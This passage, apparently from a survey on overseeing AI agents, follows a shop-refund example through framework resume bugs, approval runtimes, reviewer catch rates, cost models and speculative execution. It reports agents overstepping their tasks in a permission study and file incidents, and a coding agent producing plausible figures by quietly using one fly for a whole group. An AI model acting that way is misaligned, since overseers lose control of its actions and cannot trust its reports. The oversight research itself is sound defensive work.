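| pydantic-graph | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Yes | Not tested |

The gaps make it misleading to rank the frameworks by their number of passes. LlamaIndex Workflows also has another way of waiting for a person, which repeats the work before the pause, according to a warning in its documentation. pydantic-graph passed partly because it couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step and therefore couldn't repeat any work.

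According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run would continue "without re-running completed work", but in Khan's test it ran a completed step again. CrewAI had rebuilt its internal state from the beginning, so its final total was correct, and only the outside record showed that the effect had happened twice. If that step had charged a card, a developer looking at CrewAI's state would not have seen the second charge.

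After a crash, LangGraph repeated a task whose result it had already saved, which contradicts its documentation. This is worse than the refund example, where the agent crashed before it could save the receipt. When a person returned to an earlier decision and changed "yes" to "no", LangGraph continued with "yes". When 16 processes resumed from one approval at the same time, the approved action ran 16 times.

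Khan worked alone and had not released the test code when the paper came out, so others could not yet repeat the tests. The fork and validity failures appeared in all five LangGraph versions that Khan tried, which suggests that they weren't short-lived bugs. Two other faults appeared in some versions but not others. A shop that relies on a framework to resume safely should therefore test it again after every update, for instance by interrupting a trial refund halfway, resuming it, and counting the refunds recorded in the payment system.

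### What the repair costs

Khan also wrote REMIT, a repair for LangGraph that sits between the framework and its storage. With REMIT, a changed answer leads to the right branch, and LangGraph rejects invalid data instead of saving it. The time for a full pause-and-resume sequence stayed within 5% of normal. On one machine, a short operation measured by itself took 39% longer.

An optional check in REMIT prevents several processes from using the same approval at once. It is off by default because LangGraph uses the same call to inspect a paused run and to resume it. With the check on, a colleague who looked at the pending refund would use up the approval unless the program marked the call as an inspection. The repairs Khan reports don't cover the work LangGraph repeats after a crash, so the shop would still need a stable key for its refunds.

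A more thorough option is to replace the framework's way of saving progress. DBOS, which stores each step's result in a database and reuses it after a crash, passed all of Khan's tests, including the crash test. It took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph to respond to a person's answer, but that would hardly matter to a shop whose reviewer takes four hours. DBOS can also crash after the payment company has made a refund but before DBOS has recorded the result, so each refund still needs a key that survives the restart.

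## Approvals that arrive late

A stable key prevents the shop from paying an approved refund twice, but it can't stop a refund that the manager approved at 2 pm and would reject at 6 pm. Whoever approves an action relies on the facts at that moment, and those facts can change while a runtime holds the action back. An approval is *stale* if the facts have changed by the time the action runs.

### Invoice 4711

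Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has to mark an invoice as paid. The company's software approves the change from "pending" to "paid", and someone then blocklists the vendor. The request is still the one that was approved, and the agent still has permission to send it, so checking the request reveals nothing wrong.

The same can happen with a genuine cancellation. At 2 pm the shop's manager approves a $400 refund for order 5871 because the goods are still in the warehouse. The warehouse ships them at 3 pm. If the runtime sends the refund at 4 pm, the customer gets both the goods and the money.

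A time limit on approvals only partly solves the problem. With a one-hour limit, the company could still pay a vendor it had blocked five minutes after the approval, and it would have to reapprove many invoices that hadn't changed. Checking whether the relevant facts have changed is better.

Even a current approval covers only the changes that the reviewer expected. Many databases contain *triggers*, small programs that run automatically after certain changes, and one of them might add a notification about invoice 4711 that nobody approved. Zhang and colleagues' runtime, EffectMatch, therefore checks both whether the approval still applies and whether the action did only what the approval allowed.

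### How EffectMatch checks an approval

Before the agent acts, the application writes an *approved outcome*, a list of the lasting changes that the action may leave behind. For the invoice, the list has one entry:

*A* = {invoice 4711, status: pending → paid}

All other data in the comparison must stay the same. Another task shows why a list is more precise than an action name such as "cancel order", which would not specify the item, the refund or the payment method. A customer wants to cancel whatever they still can in an order with a delivered phone and an unshipped phone case. The approved outcome marks the case as cancelled, refunds its price of 35 by the original payment method, and leaves the phone unchanged.

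The runtime then binds the list to its source, the current state of the task, the version of the plan and one execution. If the vendor's status is part of that state, blocking the vendor invalidates the approval. Just before the action, the runtime marks the approval as used, so a restarted agent can't use it again. If a crash follows immediately, someone has to approve the action again.

Next, the runtime carries out the agent's command in an open transaction, where it can still discard the result. It records every write to the tables it watches, including writes by triggers. In the example, the actual changes are:

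*E* = {invoice 4711, status: pending → paid; new notification about invoice 4711}

Comparing *E* with *A* gives one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | The runtime has established all the changes, and *E* = *A* |
| Diverged | The runtime has established all the changes, and *E* ≠ *A* |
| Indeterminate | The runtime can't establish that it has seen all the changes |

The invoice gets the verdict "diverged" because of the notification. The runtime discards both writes, and the invoice remains pending.

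Finally, the runtime saves its decision in a journal, which every later step must check before it starts. The database reported success for the agent's command, so without the journal a restarted program might reconcile the accounts as if the company had paid. Later steps may run only after a confirmed exact result, and a missing entry also blocks them. A compensation counts as a new action and needs its own approval, so a manager's approval of a refund does not cover reversing it.

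### How EffectMatch performed

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 12 simulated tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They worked out each task's approved outcome from the request and the initial data, then introduced faults, such as leaving out a write or altering a value. Thirty-nine combinations of task and fault produced wrong results, and they ran each combination three times. EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results, while a simpler runtime that discards work only after an error message accepted all of them. EffectMatch accepted all 36 runs without a fault.

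A larger test covered 206 tasks, again with three runs each.

| | No checks | Discard after an error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results kept, without a fault (of 618) | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results kept after a missing write (of 618) | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results kept after a repeated write (of 618) | 138 | 138 | 0 |

In the remaining faulty runs, the fault did not change the result, and EffectMatch correctly accepted them. But the approved outcome in this test was the saved result of an earlier fault-free run. Because EffectMatch was given the correct result in advance, the test shows only that it compares results reliably. The 12 tasks are better evidence, although the researchers probably wrote those approvals more carefully than a busy manager would.

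Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of EffectMatch to see what would go wrong.

| Part removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the approved outcome | All 117 wrong results became permanent |
| Binding to one execution | The approval worked for the wrong execution in all 36 runs, and a replayed request had a second effect in all 20 |
| Check of the approval's source | An approval from an untrusted source worked in all 20 runs |
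| Saved decision | A later step went ahead despite a known mismatch in all 20 runs |

These tests targeted whichever part was missing, so they show that each part has an effect but not how often a shop would need it. EffectMatch also rejected the stale and reused approvals in a further set of 80 multi-step cases.

In tests with live agents, all 108 runs produced the correct result, including the 54 without EffectMatch. The agents made no mistakes for it to catch. In three of the 54 runs with EffectMatch, it failed to save a correct result until the researchers corrected how it handled the end of a run. None of the experiments had a person approve an action and then let hours pass.

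### What EffectMatch needs from others

EffectMatch can prevent a wrong result only if the outside service lets it inspect the result before it becomes permanent, as a database can. With other services, EffectMatch can restrict the request and check the outcome afterwards. In a test with GitHub, a website for sharing code, it detected a wrongly changed title in all 40 runs and blocked the next step, but the wrong title remained.

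Developers also have to register every route by which an action could make a lasting change. If EffectMatch finds a route that it can neither watch nor block, it does not run the action. Its PostgreSQL version locks the relevant tables during the check, which is acceptable for a few milliseconds but not for four hours. The person therefore has to approve the action before it starts.

The approved outcome must come from someone other than the agent. If the shop's manager copies it from the agent's notes, the outcome will list the cancellation of order 5817, and EffectMatch will find an exact match.

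Somebody also has to decide which facts count as the state of the task. If the vendor's status isn't among them, the company will pay a blocked vendor. If the shop includes its whole stock list, every chair sale will invalidate approvals for lamps, and the manager may never catch up.

### When nobody answers

A reviewer may be asleep, ill or busy, so a runtime needs a rule for approval requests that get no answer. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that controls and records agents' actions on a personal computer. It holds certain kinds of action for a person's approval while the agent continues other work. If the user has set a time limit and nobody answers within it, PunkGo treats the request as rejected.

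If a request is rejected or expires, the agent loses 20% of the budget that PunkGo had reserved for the action. This discourages agents from flooding the user with requests, but it also penalizes them when the user is just asleep. When a person does approve, PunkGo checks the agent's permissions again because they may have changed during the wait. This check wouldn't catch the blocked vendor, because the agent's permissions haven't changed. PunkGo also has agents carry out their own actions, so a hold prevents an effect only if the agent waits for the answer.

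In *AESP*, Wang (2026) proposes a similar rule for agents that make payments. Payments within the owner's limits go through automatically, and the rest go to the owner for review. By default, a request expires after 30 minutes, which counts as a rejection. Most requests made overnight would expire before the shop's reviewer arrived. Wang describes how to test the protocol but leaves the results to a later report.

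Treating silence as refusal blocks correct actions along with wrong ones. If the shop's agent asks for approval of 50 cancellations, one of them wrong, and nobody answers, 49 customers don't get the cancellations they asked for. Refusal can also cause a new mistake, such as when the request to cancel order 5871 expires and the warehouse ships goods the customer no longer wants.

*Optimistic rollups* process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger, and post the results to it. During a *challenge period*, computers that check the results can submit a proof that one is false. If no challenge succeeds, the system treats the result as approved and makes it final. On Arbitrum, one of these rollups, the period is typically 6.4 days.

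The period has to be long because silence doesn't always mean agreement. An attacker with enough control over Ethereum could block the proofs until the deadline passes and then steal funds. *Stage 1 update*, a post on the forum of L2BEAT, which monitors rollups, estimates that detecting such an attack and moving to a clean version of the blockchain would take around six days. Adding a day for the challenge itself gives a minimum of seven, though the post announces a reduction to five. Another forum post, *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, considers an even simpler way to shorten the wait, by accepting that such attacks are extremely unlikely and no longer guarding against them.

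If silence counts as consent, all 50 of the shop's cancellations would go ahead, including the wrong one. Rollups can use this rule because several parties can check a result, a computation settles who is right, and withdrawals to Ethereum wait until the period ends. A shop may have only one reviewer, and deciding which lamps a customer meant takes judgement. If the shop does use this rule, it should start the waiting period only when the reviewer opens the case, so that a day off sick doesn't count as approval.

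### What a late reviewer can see and do

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports GoEX's argument for reviewing results instead of requests. They prepared 38 pairs of actions that looked identical beforehand, but one action in each pair had a hidden side effect. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the requests, it let eight pairs through and held back 30, so it allowed eight harmful actions and blocked or delayed 30 harmless ones. A stricter or more lenient reviewer would only have traded one kind of error for the other. Comparing the actual results distinguished the two actions in all 38 pairs.

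But a result can look right even when the work behind it was wrong. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. One agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Its figures were within the accepted range, but when the researchers traced its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the group, which happened to move at close to the average speed. A reviewer who had checked only the figures would have approved them.

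Tracing the steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A reviewer with 50 cancellations to check can't read that much about each one.

Watching an agent while it works leaves more time to intervene but less time to think. Passi and Singh therefore suggest that an interface should show a few telling signs instead of everything. In the laboratory, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate as the fly walks, and if they don't, something is wrong with the data. This check is quick, but it can miss errors. For example, one programming language counts from zero and another from one, and confusing them can shift every label by a video frame while the plot still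 looks right. Similarly, the shop could display the order number from the customer's message beside the number of the cancelled order.

Passi and Singh also discuss *steering*, or setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. The laboratory debated how much of the method to prescribe. In one small experiment, an agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with brief ones, but used more tokens. Limits set in advance work like GoEX's damage confinement, and they matter most when review comes late.

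Finding a mistake is of little use if the reviewer can't act on it. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its access or demand that it repeat the work. Otherwise reviewers may take the blame for failures they had no power to prevent. The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from case studies at one laboratory. The researchers there examined finished runs, so even the example of live monitoring didn't come from someone supervising an agent at work.

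### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests probably concern safe commands. But in a test with dangerous commands, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier caught 937 (89%), according to a blog post by Hyrax about the new default. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

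Anthropic uses the comparison to justify letting the classifier decide by default, so an independent test would be welcome. The share of dangerous commands caught is also not very informative without the number of false alarms, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%.

Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and concludes that users read plans carefully but click through individual requests. Plans may also give people more to disagree with, because a safe plan can still be a poor way to do the job. Either way, asking users to approve a whole plan is worth trying. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent whose users review a plan first and the resulting code later.

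*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who reviewed an agent's requests as it worked approved 96 of 238 actions that overstepped its task (40.3%). Another group wrote their own permission rules and saw only the requests that those rules referred to them. They approved 133 of 199 such actions (66.8%). The two groups saw different selections of requests, so the rules may not explain the difference.

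Some people never look at approval requests, and others can't tell what they mean. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent do everything without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a script called "setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

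In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they sometimes gave up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study recommends that each approval request show whether the user could recover from the action.

Most of these figures come from people answering requests while an agent works. The shop's reviewer at 6 pm isn't holding up an agent and can see what happened, but has to reconstruct a four-hour-old case. That reviewer might do better or worse than 13.6%.

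### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them. As Zhang notes in the PunkGo paper, this includes being able to intervene in a system's operation or interrupt it. Under the article, overseers should also be able to override or reverse the system's output. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but an ordinary shop's refund agent would probably not qualify.

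The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which Zhang says apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The requirement works only if someone can still reverse the output. A recruiter can ignore a recommendation on a screen. But suppose an agent emails an applicant a rejection, and a reviewer overrides it the next day. By the time the employer invites the applicant to an interview, the applicant may have accepted another job. To keep the decision reversible, the employer would have to hold the email until the reviewer had looked at the application.

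## Choosing between a fast answer and a checked one

An employer that holds every rejection email for a reviewer can still change its mind, but all the applicants wait longer, including those the agent judged correctly. The shop has the same choice with each refund. Its agent can send the refund at once and have a reviewer check it later, or the runtime can hold it until the reviewer approves it. With a few estimates, the shop can work out which option costs less on average.

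### A rule for one action

The table lists the quantities the shop needs. The figures are illustrative, and a real shop would have to estimate its own.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the $400 refund |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the refund is wrong | 0.02 |
| *q* | Chance that the reviewer catches a wrong refund | 0.8 |
| *D* | Hours until the review | 2 or 4 |
| *h* | Harm per hour while the error stands | $1 |
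| *c* | Cost of compensation | $15 |
| *L*(*D*) | Loss that nobody can recover by the time of the review | $0 up to two hours, then $120 |
| *w* | Cost per hour of making the customer wait | $0.50 |
| *s*·*r* | Chance that the approval goes stale, times the cost if it does | $0 |

*L*(*D*) jumps after two hours because the payment company can stop the refund only until then. After that, the shop has to ask customers to pay the money back, and on average it loses 30% of the $400.

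If the shop acts first, it pays for the error, the compensation and the unrecoverable loss whenever a refund is wrong and the reviewer notices. If the reviewer misses the error, the shop bears its full cost, *M*. The expected cost of acting first is therefore:

*p*·*q*·(*hD* + *c* + *L*(*D*)) + *p*·(1 − *q*)·*M*

If the shop waits, a refund that the reviewer rejects never goes out. The shop pays for the delay, for stale approvals, and for the errors the reviewer misses:

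*wD* + *s*·*r* + *p*·(1 − *q*)·*M*

The last term is the same in both, since a reviewer who would miss the error afterwards would presumably also miss it beforehand. It drops out, and acting first is cheaper when:

*p*·*q*·(*hD* + *c* + *L*(*D*)) < *wD* + *s*·*r*

| Review after | Acting first | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 0.02 × 0.8 × ($2 + $15 + $0) = $0.27 | $1.00 |
| Four hours | 0.02 × 0.8 × ($4 + $15 + $120) = $2.22 | $2.00 |

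With a two-hour review the shop should act first, and with a four-hour review it should wait. The second result is close, and it reverses if fewer than 1.8% of refunds are wrong, or if one approval in 100 goes stale at a cost of $50. A shop that measured only its agent's working time, as in Cordon's headline figures, would leave out the customer's wait and conclude that waiting has no downside.

Acting first becomes cheaper again once the review delay reaches about four and a half hours, because the cost of waiting grows every hour while the unrecoverable loss jumps only once, at two hours. With an eight-hour review, acting first costs $2.29 and waiting costs $4.00.

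The shop can also combine the two. If the reviewer comes at 6 pm, the runtime can hold a 2 pm refund until 4 pm and then send it, so that the payment company can still stop it when the reviewer arrives. This costs $1.27 ($1.00 for the two-hour wait and $0.27 for the two hours of risk), which is less than either acting at once or waiting the full four hours. But if the reviewer is late and arrives at 6:30, the shop has paid for the delay and can no longer undo the refund.

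Reviewing sooner helps even more. If the reviewer came after two hours instead of four, the cost per refund would fall from $2.00 to $0.27. At 30 refunds an hour, the shop would save about $52 an hour, which could pay for a second reviewer.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice between developing a natural area now and preserving it until people know more about its value. Development is permanent, but a preserved area can still be developed later. They showed that anyone who compares only the average benefits, and ignores what people will learn later, will be too ready to develop. Being able to decide later has a value, usually called *option value*, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

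In the refund example, this value is *p*·*q*·*L*(*D*). Waiting four hours keeps the chance to avoid a $120 loss, worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $120 = $1.92 on average. It also avoids $0.30 of harm and compensation, but the delay costs $2.00. With a two-hour review, the option is worth nothing because the shop can still stop the refund when the reviewer arrives.

The option to wait is also worthless if the reviewer approves everything, since the shop then learns nothing by waiting. Waiting can itself be irreversible. If the runtime holds a genuine cancellation until 6 pm and the warehouse ships the goods at 3 pm, the shop can no longer keep them. In such cases, the shop has to compare the possible loss from acting now with the possible loss from waiting, because either choice may be irreversible.

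### Where the estimates can mislead

The cost of missed errors drops out only if the reviewer is equally good before and after the refund. Let *q*₁ be the chance of catching an error beforehand and *q*₂ the chance afterwards. Acting first is then cheaper when:

*p*·*q*₂·(*hD* + *c* + *L*(*D*)) < *wD* + *s*·*r* + *p*·(*q*₂ − *q*₁)·*M*

Visible results may make errors easier to spot, as GoEX's developers argued. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors beforehand and 80% afterwards, and a missed error costs $400, the extra term adds $1.60 to the right-hand side of the four-hour calculation. That side rises from $2.00 to $3.60, so the shop should act first. But a reviewer may also be reluctant to reject a refund that has already gone out, because somebody then has to recover the money. If the reviewer instead catches 80% beforehand and 60% afterwards, the left-hand side is $1.67 and the right-hand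 side $0.40, which strongly favours waiting.

The EffectMatch experiments support the first possibility, since comparing results distinguished every harmful action from its harmless counterpart. However, a program made those comparisons, whereas a human reviewer might approve a harmful action to avoid the trouble of rejecting it.

The rule only compares acting first with waiting, and both may be bad. If the shop's reviewer caught only 13.6% of errors, like the human testers in Anthropic's comparison, acting first would cost $0.38 and waiting $2.00. The lower figure wouldn't mean the agent is safe to act alone, because missed errors would add an average of $6.91 per refund either way, compared with $1.60 when the reviewer catches 80%. Improving the reviewer or the agent would help this shop more than choosing when to review.

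It may not know *p* well enough either. If a person checks 50 refunds and finds one wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from below 0.1% to above 10%. The four-hour decision changes at an error rate of 1.8%, well inside that range.

The rule also doesn't account for reviewers rejecting correct refunds, which they sometimes do. If the shop waited for the review, the customer doesn't get money that the shop owes. If the shop paid before the review, it tries to take that money back, which will probably annoy the customer more.

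### When the agent repeats a mistake

If the first review comes after four hours, an agent that makes 30 refunds an hour will already have made 120. If the errors are unrelated, two or three of those refunds are wrong, and the rule for a single action covers them. But errors can share a cause. For example, if the shop changes the format of its order numbers, the agent might misread every one.

In that case all 120 refunds could be wrong. The payment company can still stop the 60 from the last two hours, but the other 60 cost the shop $120 each, or $7,200. Compensation for all 120 adds $1,800. If this happens on one shift in 100, it adds an average of 75 cents to the cost of each refund, which makes waiting clearly better than acting first. With a two-hour review it adds only 15 cents, because the shop can still stop all 60 refunds made by then.

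A cap limits this loss without making everyone wait. If the shop allows 20 unreviewed refunds and holds the rest, it can lose at most $2,400 to a repeated mistake. A limit of five refunds an hour also allows 20 by the time of the review, but ten of them are then less than two hours old and still recoverable, so the loss falls to $1,200.

A cap on the number of refunds doesn't limit their size. When the review comes after four hours, acting first is cheaper for refunds below about $353, assuming the unrecoverable loss is always 30% of the amount and the other figures stay the same. The shop could send those refunds at once and hold larger ones. Since someone could split a $1,000 refund into four of $250, the shop would also need to limit the total refunded to each customer and to all customers together.

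The runtime should enforce these limits outside the model. As soon as a reviewer rejects a refund, it should also hold all further refunds of the same kind until someone knows whether the mistake was isolated.

### Running ahead on guesses

An agent can save time by preparing for what will probably happen next, without making anyone rely on an unchecked result. Computer processors have long done this through *speculative execution*, in which they carry out instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them and discard the work if it doesn't.

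*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applies speculative execution to agents. While a slow model or service works on one step, a faster model guesses the answer, and the system starts the next step from that guess. If the guess was right, the next step is already under way when the real answer arrives. If it was wrong, the system discards the work based on it and runs the next step from the real answer.

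When two language models played chess, the waiting player guessed the opponent's next move and began analysing its own reply. With three guesses per turn, one was right 54.7% of the time, and games of 30 moves took 19.5% less time. If *g* is the chance of a correct guess and guessing takes no time, the saving approaches *g*/(1 + *g*), or about 35% for these games. The actual saving was smaller because guessing takes time and some correct guesses led to positions that needed little thought. Because this method overlaps at most two steps, even perfect guesses can save only half the time. Guessing further ahead can save more but wastes more work.

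For customer service in a simulated shop, the fast models correctly predicted 22% to 38% of the calls the agent would need, such as looking up an order. Ye and colleagues infer that the agent could answer faster in roughly a third of turns, because guessing takes two or three seconds while a customer takes about 30 seconds to type a message. They measured the accuracy of the guesses but not the time saved.

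Looking up an order on a wrong guess does no harm, but cancelling one would. Ye and colleagues therefore require that a wrongly guessed call either have no visible effect or be reversible. They count a refund or replacement as reversing a call, which is a lenient standard given what happened to the shop's $400.

They also tested a version that acts on guesses before anyone confirms them. Once a second, a fast model adjusted a setting that controls how a computer divides its time between programs. A slower model studied the results and overwrote the setting every 10 to 15 seconds. During recovery from a bad setting, a measure of the slowest responses averaged 37.93 milliseconds with both models and 54.00 with the slow model alone. The pair found the best setting in 10 to 15 seconds, while the slow model alone took about 200. The pair also cost less to run because they finished sooner. The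 fast model alone settled on a worse setting.

As the rule would suggest, acting first and reviewing later works here because the delay is only a few seconds, a number is easy to overwrite, and little is permanently lost. None of these conditions holds for a refund checked four hours later.

### Which guesses an agent may act on

Coding agents often need to run commands that change files, so restricting guesses to look-ups would rule out much of their work. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) runs guessed commands in an isolated copy of the agent's files. It uses the result only if the agent then issues exactly the same command and the original files are still as they were when copied. The second condition guards against changes made in the meantime, which are also what make approvals stale.

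AOSpec targets slow commands, because the 17% of calls that took at least a second accounted for 97% of the time spent on tools. In replays of recorded command-line tasks, it reduced the average total time by 11.8% when the main model wrote slowly and by 32.5% when it wrote fast. AOSpec excludes commands whose effects can't be isolated, such as payments and emails.

Guesses also cost money, since a model has to do work that the system may throw away. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, proposes a rule for when they are worthwhile. If *g* is the chance that a guess is right, *V* the value of the time it would save and *C* the cost of the extra model call, the system should run ahead when:

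*g*·*V* − (1 − *g*)·*C* ≥ (1 − *α*)·*C*

The operator sets *α* between 0, which favors saving money, and 1, which favors saving time. In one of Fareed's examples, a call costs $0.0165 and a correct guess saves five seconds, each worth one cent. With a 40% chance of success, the left-hand side is about $0.010. That exceeds the threshold of about $0.008 when *α* is 0.5, so the operator goes ahead on the guess, but when *α* is 0 the threshold is $0.0165 and the operator waits.

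The rule has no term for harm outside the system, such as *h* or *L*(*D*) in the shop's rule. Fareed therefore applies it only to steps that meet at least one of three conditions:

- The step has no side effects.
- Running it again with the right input leaves the same final state as if the wrong run had never happened.
- The system holds its outside effects until it has confirmed the guess.

A step that meets none of these conditions must wait, however much time it would save. The second condition is the weakest because another program can read a wrong database entry before it is corrected, just as the sales agent read the stock count before it sold the lamps.

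Fareed tested the rule only on made-up numbers. In a simulation of 10,000 guesses, stopping wrong ones partway reduced the total cost from $135.00 to $106.62. This confirms the arithmetic, but a real system also spends time making guesses and checking them, which the simulation didn't measure.

*SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence against letting an agent act early whenever it is confident. Its system remembers each user's past tool calls and offers the most similar one as a draft. For example, if a user asked for Google's share price yesterday and wants Apple's today, most of yesterday's call can stay. The model checks the draft in one go and writes only the rest, so its output is the same as it would be without a draft. On four sets of test tasks, it wrote calls 1.18 to 1.74 times as fast as without drafts. Almost all of the system's advantage over a memory that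 was never updated came from keeping the memory up to date.

Drafting a tool call is harmless, but a system could execute the draft before the model has checked it. Song and colleagues simulated this with streams of 400 calls, nearly half of them to tools with irreversible effects.

| Policy | Wrong irreversible actions per stream | Harmless early executions per stream |
|---|---|---|
| Execute every draft early | 124 | 255 |
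| Execute risky drafts early only if they closely match the request | 40 | 244 |
| Never execute risky drafts early | 0 | 214 |

The last policy also delayed about 41 correct calls per stream. It took zero wrong early actions by definition, because it never acts early, so the useful result is how small its drawbacks were. The middle policy failed because a wrong draft can look almost exactly like a right one. In replays of real model calls, some wrong drafts had a similarity score of 0.9995 out of 1. An order number with two digits swapped would also look very similar. The gate depends on correct tool labels and wouldn't hold back a refund tool that someone had marked as safe.

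The shop could use these methods while it waits for the reviewer. Most refunds are correct, so "approved" is usually a good guess. The agent can draft the customer's email and look up a replacement at 2 pm, and the runtime can release the email at 6 pm if the reviewer approves the refund. This leaves less work to do after the review, but the customer still waits four hours for the refund.

### Checking difficult requests before they change anything

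An automated check is a compromise, since it delays the refund by seconds instead of hours. But running it on every request slows down simple ones and may introduce new mistakes. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) therefore tests a system that checks only the requests it classifies as difficult.

After each message from the customer, a language model labels the conversation "simple" or "complex". The "complex" label is meant for requests where several orders or actions affect each other, or where the customer has named a fallback, such as "exchange it if you have my size, otherwise refund me", and not for every long conversation. The model repeats the check because many such conflicts emerge only after the agent has looked up the order. Once a conversation is labeled complex, it keeps that label.

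In complex conversations, the agent can ask the customer to resolve a conflict, and the model has to reconsider every change to the shop's records before making it. It checks whether the change has the right order and item numbers, fits what the customer said earlier, and still allows the remaining requests to be carried out. One customer wanted to cancel one order and then change a laptop in another, paying with a particular card. The ordinary agent risked merging the two requests and forgetting which card to use. With the check, the agent cancelled the first order, then confirmed the details of the second before changing it.

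The researchers used simulated customers and ran each task four times, counting it as passed if the agent succeeded at least three times. They had identified 61 of the 114 shop tasks as containing a conflict.

| Simulated customer and agent | Conflict tasks passed (of 61) | All tasks passed (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 37 → 45 | 67 → 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT 5.5 | 48 → 53 | 96 → 89 |
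| Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 41 → 45 | 89 → 93 |

Results on the conflict tasks improved in all three setups. In the second row, however, if passes rose by five on the conflict tasks but fell by seven overall, they fell from 48 to 36 on the other 53 tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that routine tasks dilute the benefit, but dilution could only shrink an average gain, not turn it into a loss. They also report that no routine task received the extra checks, which makes the drop harder to explain.

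The router may also miss many conflicts. In the first setup, it sent only 29 of the 244 conflict-task runs to the stricter path. On a smaller set of 50 airline tasks, passes rose from 34 to 39 with one agent and from 37 to 42 with another.

In eight shop tasks that succeeded only with the stricter path, the average time rose from 36.3 to 74.1 seconds and the average number of tool calls from 4.6 to 9.5. Customers sent only slightly more messages, 7.0 compared with 6.3. The call breakdown doesn't account for the extra calls, so it is unclear what the agents used them for.

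For the shop, 38 extra seconds cost about half a cent per refund. If such a check caught half the errors, *p* would fall from 0.02 to 0.01, and acting first with a four-hour review would cost $1.11, well below the $2.00 for waiting. This assumes the human reviewer remains as good at catching the remaining errors, but the check would probably catch the easy ones, such as an order number that differs from the customer's message, and leave the hard ones to the reviewer.

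### Tiers by stakes and reversibility

A shop can't estimate eight quantities for every action, so it sorts actions into tiers and sets one policy for each. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the level of oversight on the stakes of an action, its reversibility, and the agent's *affordances*, meaning what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that picks its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs closer monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure, because its failures can be harder to notice and can spread.

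Monitoring is mostly automated. A program watches the agent and stops it or alerts a person if something looks wrong. Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it, and across several steps, because no single check catches everything. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

Other tiered rules use different criteria, and each has a weakness in the shop.

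| Basis of the tiers | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The five classes in *Can You Undo It?* | The classes ignore how much harm a mistake would do |
| Amount | The payment limits in AESP | An email that reveals a customer's address costs nothing to send |
| Difficulty | The router by Chen and colleagues | A simple request can have serious consequences |
| Stakes, reversibility and affordances | Partnership on AI | The report gives examples of each factor but no way to weigh them against each other |

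Even reversibility can be hard to determine from a list. Partnership on AI lists financial transfers as an example of irreversible actions and calls to outside services that can sometimes be undone as an example of reversible ones. A refund sent through a payment company fits both descriptions, but it is reversible only if the undo window is still open when the reviewer arrives.

The shop could therefore sort its actions by the loss that would remain at the time of the review.

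| | The shop can still undo it when the reviewer arrives | The shop can no longer undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Act at once, such as by reserving lamps for a customer | Act at once within a cap, such as for refunds under $353 |
| Large loss | Run an automated check, then act, such as when changing the price of every lamp in an unpublished catalogue | Wait for a person, such as before a $40,000 refund |

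Whether an agent acts immediately or waits for review should depend on the reviewer's working hours. A refund that can go out at 4 pm on a weekday may have to wait for review if it is requested on Friday night, or may have to go out unreviewed because the customer would otherwise wait until Monday, depending on how much harm the delay would do.

### How often to ask

Asking often makes sense when an agent is new, because the shop doesn't yet know how many of its refunds are wrong. Fareed recommends a similar period for speculative execution. The system first makes at least 100 guesses without using the results, then uses them for 1% of traffic and gradually for all of it. The shop could likewise have a person decide on the agent's first 100 proposed refunds, then let a few go through unreviewed. Fareed also returns to the trial stage for 24 hours whenever someone installs a new version of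 a model. That is sensible for refunds too, since a new version may make different mistakes.

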